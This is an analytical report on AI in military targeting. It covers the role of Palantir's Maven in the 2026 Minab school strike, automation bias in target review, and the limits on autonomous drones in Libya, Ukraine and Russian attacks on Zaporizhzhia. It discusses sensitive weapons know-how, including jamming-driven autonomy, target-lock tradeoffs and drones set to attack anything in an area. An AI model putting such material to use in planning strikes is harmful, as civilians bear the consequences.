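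Taken literally, his figures mean that planners spent between 52 and 104 hours on each target in 2003 and less than two and a half minutes on each in 2026, assuming a 40-hour week. That would be a more than thousandfold gain in productivity. Sankar was promoting his company's product, though, and other people may have reviewed the targets afterwards. His figures are best read as describing how little planning labour the software needs, rather than how long review takes.

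*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, gives a similar account with less dramatic numbers. People familiar with the war's preparation said that staff in past wars took hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, they said, staff did much of this in several minutes with Maven.

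A war can start quickly without a rushed check of every target, because buildings don't move and analysts can study them for months before anyone orders an attack. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), many of the sites were probably on lists that Central Command had built up over decades and that military lawyers had examined. Reviewers would then look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

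Spending half an hour on that final check for each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. With ten or eleven people working at any one time, around the clock, it would take two days. The number of strikes alone therefore doesn't explain why a target would get only a brief look. However, planners would have to settle the list two days in advance, and reviewers would need current pictures of every site.

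When a target is on a prepared list, each approval makes it look safer to approve again, even when later reviewers have checked only that someone approved it before. If a building's use has changed in the meantime, even ten years of such approvals don't show that it is still a valid target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once been part of it.

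Reports of the death toll differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media reported that 168 children alone were killed, while Democracy Now! reported more than 170 people dead and Futurism more than 175 pupils and staff.

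The most detailed count comes from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, and appears in *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, a report by the Iranian outlet Mehr News. He listed at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child, for a total of 156. Some of the disagreement may come from whom each count includes, since not all the victims were pupils or staff.

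The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials who took part in it told Bloomberg that the strike followed a series of smaller failures:

- **The target record was wrong.** The US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
- **The correction went to the wrong place.** An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database.
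- **Planners were in a hurry.** The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets.
- **Nobody from the civilian-harm team looked at the site.** Central Command's team, by then down to one person, had no part in the planning.
- **Some staff relied too much on Maven.** They expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not say why.

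Commercial satellite pictures show that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the base. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing The New York Times, reports that the targeting officials relied on images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. These dates are hard to reconcile, because a clear picture from 2019 should have shown the features visible in 2018. The images may have been older than reported, or the officials may have failed to recognise what was in them.

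Either way, the pictures were far older than the US military's 2009 rules allowed, though the current rules are classified and may set a different limit.

Whether AI contributed to the strike depends on which part of the process one examines. There is no public evidence that software mistook the school for a military building. People had labelled the site correctly years earlier, when it was still part of the base, and then failed to update the label. Albergotti reached the same conclusion in March, when former officials told him humans were to blame.

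But staff did load the site into Maven with its old label, and the system recommended it as one of the first day's targets. Reliance on the software also seems to have weakened the human check, because a reviewer who believed Maven would flag an old record had less reason to look for a new picture. Officials involved in the investigation gave this account six months after Albergotti's article, and it adds to his explanation more than it contradicts it.

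Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim may accurately describe its contract. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. The records could therefore go unchecked because the company and the military each assume that the other is checking them.

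In this case, Central Command used Maven under pressure, with fewer civilian-protection staff and a mistaken idea of what the software did. This casts doubt on CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", though the software may still be capable of it.

A proper review might still have failed because, according to Albergotti, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. If something looked odd, the usual practice was to ask for a computer comparison of the images, but he could not establish whether anyone did. As in the Uruzgan strike, someone had noticed a sign that the target was civilian, but the information didn't reach the people who made the decision.

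The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the Minab target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd the same day were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding isn't binding on any court, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

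Some of these findings could change when more evidence comes out. The accounts of the Pentagon's investigation come from anonymous officials, who may want to blame the software, the staffing cuts or the political leadership. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to hold the report back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of early December, the report does not appear to be public. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill both include language meant to force its release, although the House version only requires the Pentagon to give it to a committee.

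### Could software have caught the mistake?

The Minab strike is also the best argument for using more software. The people who maintained the target list missed a school that had been operating openly for years, and an ordinary internet search would have found it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A program could run such a search for every target on a list overnight and compare old and new satellite pictures of each site, without skipping any from fatigue.

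Such a check could also make human review more practical. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 sites on a target list are really schools, clinics or homes. A program compares each site with public maps and recent pictures, and flags 16 of the 20 mistakes, but also 5 percent of the correct targets.

| | Reviewers check everything | Reviewers check only what the program flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sites to check | 10,000 | 515 |
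| Hours at 30 minutes each | 5,000 | 258 |
| Mistakes the reviewers see | 20 | 16 |

The reviewers would see 80 percent of the mistakes in about 5 percent of the time, although only about 3 percent of the flags would point to real mistakes. Software errors do much less harm here than in choosing targets, because a false alarm wastes half an hour of work, while a false target can lead to deaths.

There is little evidence that this works in practice. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the source was anonymous and gave no numbers, and the anomalies could be anything from a school wrongly listed as a target to a misspelled place name.

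The stronger evidence is that public listings and commercial pictures both showed the school, so a program that checked them could have found it. This makes Minab an easy case for such a check. Many of the people whom US forces killed by mistake in Iraq and Syria were in ordinary houses, which aren't listed online. A map also can't show who is in a car, so it wouldn't have helped in Kabul or Barisha. And an army that knows about the check could evade it by listing its headquarters as a clinic.

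Automation bias is a problem here too. The four mistakes that the program misses in the example would reach the reviewers without a flag, or not at all, and the staff might take the lack of a flag as proof that the sites were safe to attack. Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven in this way before it had the feature, and they would have more reason to do so now.

The Pentagon could test the new feature on old target lists, starting with the one that contained the Minab school. Testers would add other civilian sites with false military labels, then have one group of reviewers work with the software's warnings and another without them. They would need to count the planted sites each group approved, including those the software failed to flag. If the group with the software approved more of the unflagged sites than the other group, the warnings would be making reviewers less careful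 about targets the software didn't flag.

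## What limits autonomous strikes in practice?

The risk to civilians affects where armed forces use autonomous weapons, but it is one of several limits and doesn't seem to be the strongest everywhere. These weapons are best established against targets that sensors easily recognise, such as incoming missiles and enemy radars. Few civilians are usually near those targets, so it's hard to tell whether armed forces chose them to protect civilians or because the weapons work best against them.

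The war in Ukraine is a better test of what limits autonomous strikes. Jamming at the front cuts drones off from their operators, yet the only reported killings of soldiers there by self-targeting drones happened during one Ukrainian trial in 2024. The best-documented deaths from such drones happened in a city, where a Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026.

### Why the limits are hard to separate

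An armed force may hold back an autonomous weapon for at least six reasons. The weapon may misidentify its target, hit the force's own troops, or be expensive or scarce. Civilians may be nearby, policy may forbid the weapon's use, or commanders may not trust it. These reasons overlap. A commander may distrust a weapon because it misidentifies targets, and a government may ban it out of concern for civilians.

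In this invented example, software recognises 80 percent of enemy trucks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian trucks for them. Each place has five enemy trucks.

| Place | Other trucks there | Enemy trucks marked | Other trucks marked | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | None | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Farmland | 20 civilian | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Town | 200 civilian | 4 | 10 | 71% |
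| Front line | 5 friendly, same model as the enemy's | 4 | 4 | 50% |

A commander who kept this weapon out of the town might be protecting civilians or just saving ammunition. Software that misidentified only one civilian truck in 1,000 would help with both, since about 5 percent of its marks in the town would be wrong. But it would still do badly at the front, because both armies drive the same truck and it would also need data on where its own side's vehicles were.

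### Missiles, aircraft and radars

Ship and air defences such as Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes, and the crew decides when to switch them on. An incoming missile is easy to tell from most other things in the sky. Few civilians are usually near a warship at sea, although an airliner may pass overhead. There appears to be no public count of how often crews let these systems fire automatically.

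The Harpy, an Israeli weapon developed in the 1980s, is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles an area until it finds a target. After a person chooses the area, the Harpy can spend up to nine hours searching for signals from air-defence radars before it selects a radar and dives on it.

The Harpy looks only for radar signals. Kallenborn, a weapons researcher quoted by The Verge, pointed out that a child walking down a street won't be carrying a high-powered radar, whereas software that recognises people might mistake the child for a soldier. A Harpy can still harm civilians if the radar is parked beside an apartment block, because it doesn't look for them.

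Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a 2021 Red Cross statement that armed forces were mostly using autonomous weapons against certain types of military objects, for limited periods, under close supervision and in areas without civilians. This is what we would expect if civilian risk were the main limit, but armed forces could also prefer such areas because sensors work best there and friendly troops are easier to keep away.

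Ukraine's defences against Russian drones help separate these explanations. The defence ministry says existing technology can automate up to 95 percent of an interception, with an operator choosing the target, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24. The Ukrainian company Aero Center is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs only two people. One of them would still give the final order to destroy a target, RBC-Ukraine reports.

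There are few civilians in the sky over a war zone, so civilian risk alone doesn't explain why a person still makes the final decision to strike. Ukraine's rules require it, and Ukraine's own aircraft and drones share the same sky. Removing the operator would also save little labor, because Aero Center's battery is supposed to cut staffing by 70 to 80 percent even with an operator giving the order. Human approval would be harder to maintain if dozens of drones arrived within a minute and two people had to decide about them all.

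### Libya in 2020

For years, the best-known claim that an autonomous weapon had attacked people came from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against commander Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection.

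The panel did not say that this was the first time robots had killed people by themselves, although news reports treated it that way. It did not identify a particular attack by a Kargu-2, anyone the weapon had killed, or what its operator had decided beforehand. The word "or" also means that remotely piloted drones may have carried out the attacks. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, said that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that artillery and long-range missiles in the same fighting made it even harder to say what had killed whom. Kallenborn, however, thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use.

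The panel's tables of weapons shipments are evidence that the Kargu-2 and the Harpy reached Libya, but they don't show what either weapon attacked. The panel identified the Kargu-2 there on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, and held Turkey responsible for supplying it. It identified the Harpy from pictures of wreckage, with more than 80 percent confidence.

The panel describes the targets as military convoys and retreating units, and does not estimate how many civilians were nearby. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence of autonomous killing and of any pattern in where armed forces use it.

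### How jamming pushes towards autonomy

Unlike the other limits, jamming makes autonomous weapons more attractive. When a jammer cuts the radio link, the operator can no longer steer the drone or see its video. A drone that depends on its operator will probably miss. To avoid this, armies can let the drone finish an attack that a person has already chosen, or let it find its own target.

Many Ukrainian drones can follow a target that an operator has found and marked, even if the link fails. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes this function, called "target lock". Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, called it useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. Jamming can cause this, and the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that a steep dive can also break a drone's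 satellite connection.

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian report, describes attacks on a Russian drone team that had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, a Russian-occupied village in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. A Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming stopped both. Another pilot then used a Bumblebee drone, made by a company led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The pilot selected the target and pressed a button, and the drone continued the attack after he lost contact with it. A second drone filmed the impact.

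The person made the important choice, so Bumblebee was acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. The film is good evidence that it reached the building, but nobody knew whether it had hit the soldiers inside or whether anyone else was there. The manufacturer says Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025.

The line is less clear in Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, which Ukraine said hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine also said that some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People chose the airbases and the routes, but may not have chosen each aircraft. A parked bomber is large, hard to confuse with a civilian object and surrounded mostly by military staff, so the attack fits both the civilian-risk and the identification explanations.

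An invented example shows why armies might stop at target lock. An army launches 100 drones. Thirty keep their link to the end, 50 lose it after the operator has chosen a target, and 20 lose it before. Drones with a link always hit. Target lock works four times out of five, and a drone searching by itself finds a real enemy target half the time. An ordinary drone costs $500, or $800 with an onboard computer.

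| Type of drone | Hits on enemy targets | Cost per hit | Drones left to choose a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs its operator throughout | 30 | $1,667 | 0 |
| Can finish an attack on a chosen target | 70 | $1,143 | 0 |
| Can also search for its own target | 80 | $1,000 | 20 |

Target lock adds 40 hits without taking any decisions about targets away from humans. Letting the drones search adds only ten more, and the other ten searching drones might hit nothing, a farmer or a friendly soldier.

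The balance changes if jamming starts earlier. If only 20 drones keep their link and 60 lose it before anyone has chosen a target, target lock adds 16 hits and searching adds another 30. The pressure for full autonomy therefore depends on how often operators lose contact before they find a target, and there appear to be no public figures for this.

Jamming satellite navigation also encourages autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, an earlier Russian attack drone, can navigate by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground, and can choose its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia wanted to rely less on satellite signals, which Ukraine often disrupts, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone that finds its own way isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon, because a person may still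 have chosen its target.

Reports from 2026 differ on how far Ukraine has gone toward autonomous strikes. Semafor wrote in June that AI-guided drones there were "increasingly able to choose their own targets" when jamming prevented human control. Two weeks later, Valle (2026) wrote in the Norwegian report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still flew the drones to the target, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. In August, Zhluktenko said that humans were still largely in the loop for every system in use at the front. These accounts could all be true if some drones were able to choose targets but units rarely let them.

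### The trial near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine reportedly let fully autonomous drones attack in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a trial of ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town in the east. Operators programmed the drones to fly to the front line, where they switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found in a set area. The flight took about ten minutes.

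Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, revealed the trial in June 2026. He told New Scientist that the drones had no connection to their operators and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Pilots later flew drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*.

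A drone that attacks everything doesn't distinguish soldiers from civilians. The only protection for civilians was the choice of area, which people made before launch. This probably kept the risk low in a place with so much fighting, but it wouldn't have helped a resident who had refused to leave or a Ukrainian soldier who had strayed into the area.

The results were also modest. Even if three different drones hit the two soldiers and the truck, the other seven had no known effect. No comparison is available with what ten human pilots would have achieved.

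According to UNITED24 Media, the only evidence that a fully autonomous weapon has killed soldiers is an account from one person in the arms industry. Ukraine has not confirmed his account. He said the trial was a single experiment and that Ukraine had not adopted the technology for wider use. UNIAN, citing Ars Technica, reports that such an attack would be hard to repeat because it takes careful planning and the drones might hit friendly troops or civilians.

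Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. That rule may have helped keep the drones out of regular service, but if Kokhanovskyy is right, either it did not prevent the trial or the ministry had not yet adopted it.

### Attacks on cities

The Russian drone strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian investigators think software made the final choice of target. The drone was one of about six flying together, and none was transmitting radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks had cameras and small commercial computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The investigators also examined a drone's code and said it showed the kinds of objects the drone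 had been trained to attack.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Libya or Chasiv Yar, because investigators had wreckage and reporters photographed parts of two similar drones. But the newspaper's pictures don't show the drone that killed the three people, and most of the evidence comes from officials of a country at war with Russia.

Katerina Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said these could be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone of this kind, according to Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*. She also cautioned that Russia's technology doesn't make a drone fully autonomous at every stage of a mission, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*.

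People had already put civilians at risk by sending a weapon to a petrol station in a city, where civilians were almost certain to be nearby. The software probably only chose the propane tanks, and a human pilot with the same orders could have attacked the same tanks. The drone also hit a wall on its way to the station, so the deaths may have resulted as much from poor flying as from its choice of target.

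Ukrainian officials said Russia had used the drones against petrol stations, gas tanks and military recruitment offices in Zaporizhzhia, in tests that began in May. These targets are large and don't move, so software can find them more easily than it can tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. The city also has no Russian troops for the drones to hit by mistake.

The attacks show that a large number of civilians doesn't stop every armed force from using these weapons. Russian air attacks have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, so concern for civilians is unlikely to be Russia's main reason for limiting its use of autonomous drones. Unreliable software, a shortage of parts or commanders' doubts would better explain why Russia still seems to be testing them more than four years into the full-scale war.

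Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that choose their own targets. He did not report any deaths. Crimea is occupied territory with many civilians but no Ukrainian front-line troops, so it resembles Zaporizhzhia in one important way. We can't tell how much danger the drones pose to civilians without knowing what they are allowed to attack or where in Crimea Ukraine tests them.

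### How the uses compare

| Use | What a person decided | Civilians likely nearby | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and air defences | When to switch on the automatic mode | Usually few, except airliners | Firm that forces deploy them; little on how often they fire automatically |
| Harpy | The area to search | Depends on where the radar is | Firm on what it can do; weak on what it attacked in Libya |
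| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Bumblebee and other drones with target lock | The target | Varies | Good: operators' accounts and video |
| Ukraine's airbase attack, 2025 | The bases and routes | Probably few | Ukraine's own account |
| Chasiv Yar trial, 2024 | The area and time | Probably few | One industry source |
| Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | The petrol station or other site | Many | Fairly strong on the technology |
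| Ukrainian drones in Crimea, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | A former minister's statement |

Autonomous strikes appeared first at sea, in the air and against radars, as we would expect if risk to civilians were the main limit. On that explanation, they would then have spread to parts of the front that civilians have left and stayed rare in cities, but the evidence fits this prediction less well. Soldiers at the front have the strongest reason to want drones that keep working when jammed, yet the only known autonomous killings there come from one trial of ten drones. Meanwhile, Russia has been sending drones that choose their own targets into a city for months.

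Two other limits better explain why autonomous strikes are not used at the front. One is the danger to friendly troops, who may be a few hundred metres from the enemy and have similar vehicles and uniforms. The other is unreliable identification, which increases that danger. Both limits apply less strongly to a strike on a gas tank in an enemy city.

This comparison has a serious weakness because investigators can collect wreckage in a city, but few people look for drone parts between the trenches. Even wreckage doesn't always show whether a drone chose its own target. As Kallenborn said, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." If armies had used self-targeting drones 100 times at the front and 10 times in cities, the public might still know only about the strikes in cities.

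Policy seems to limit routine use more than experiments. Ukraine's rules forbid full autonomy, but its forces have tested it. US policy allows autonomous weapons after a senior review, so a ban can't explain a lack of American use. A Ukrainian commander told Ars Technica that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and take great care to avoid civilian casualties. In his unit, the risk to civilians may limit autonomous strikes through the rules, even if nobody weighs it before each flight.

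Cost is probably a minor limit for small drones. The computers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Ferguson's *Ghost in the Machine* cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Adding a $300 computer to each would have cost $3 million a month, which is very little for a country at war. Supply may be a bigger problem for Russia, since Nvidia doesn't sell the computers there and Russian manufacturers have to get them through resellers.

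Trust is the hardest limit to measure because it depends on the others. Commanders might come to trust a drone if it made few mistakes in hundreds of attacks, but they have to let it attack to learn how often it makes them. Target lock offers a safer way to learn this, because a force can record what the software would have chosen while a person makes the real decision, and then compare the two.

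### What officers and officials say

Fedorov was the most prominent official to argue for autonomy in 2026. In May, while still defence minister, he told The New York Times that autonomous weapons were "the new nuclear weapons" and that only countries with them would be safe, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. He wanted machines to take over as much of the fighting as possible and, one day, to make lethal decisions themselves.

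Some Ukrainian commanders objected that a quick move to unmanned combat had little to do with conditions in muddy trenches. They doubted whether the weapons would work as well as whether it would be right to use them. The technology was then most useful for simpler jobs, such as helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank. A Ukrainian user told Radio Svoboda in the autumn that software could draw a box around a target a kilometre away before the operator had seen it. Such a tool helps the operator even when a person makes the final decision.

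Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a Ukrainian drone battalion, also described software as help for the operator. He said drones could follow a target over the last few metres but that a person gave the final order. After the petrol station attack, Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, called machines that decide what to strike "a risk for the whole world".

While British officials considered dropping their requirement that humans choose targets, a senior officer in US special operations urged caution. According to Semafor, he wanted troops to make sure AI used force only where they intended.

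Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader whose soldiers wounded two people on their own side in 2009, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where little can confuse a sensor. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a figure in a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He would still have welcomed software that pointed out contradictions in the reports he received on the day of the 2009 incident.

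His division matches most of the record. It also combines two limits, the risk to civilians and the difficulty of identifying targets, because a city street contains more civilians and more things that look alike. The exception is a large, fixed object in a city, such as a fuel tank. Software may recognise it easily, so difficulty identifying the target no longer prevents a strike, and civilians depend on the attacker's restraint.

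### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, would bring the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes together. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon wants to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own part of the command.

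The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. He could therefore start some of the work without a new law, but he probably couldn't create the full command.

The command's approved mission is mainly about quantity and price, despite the command's name. The command is to help the armed forces and industry quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" "while winning the cost exchange". An army wins that exchange if, for example, it destroys a $1 million vehicle with a $1,000 drone, or forces the enemy to fire a $100,000 missile at the drone. None of this requires the drone to choose its own target, and the mission statement doesn't mention who will choose it.

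The command would therefore work first on cost and supply, which seem to limit small autonomous drones less than identification and danger to friendly troops do. But supply may matter more for the United States than for Ukraine. Ferguson doubts that American industry can build as many drones as the Pentagon wants, or that they would survive an enemy's countermeasures.

A much larger fleet could still increase the pressure for autonomy. If commanders launched 500 attack drones within an hour, and a person needed 20 minutes to find and choose each target, they would need about 170 people choosing targets at once and a working link to every drone.
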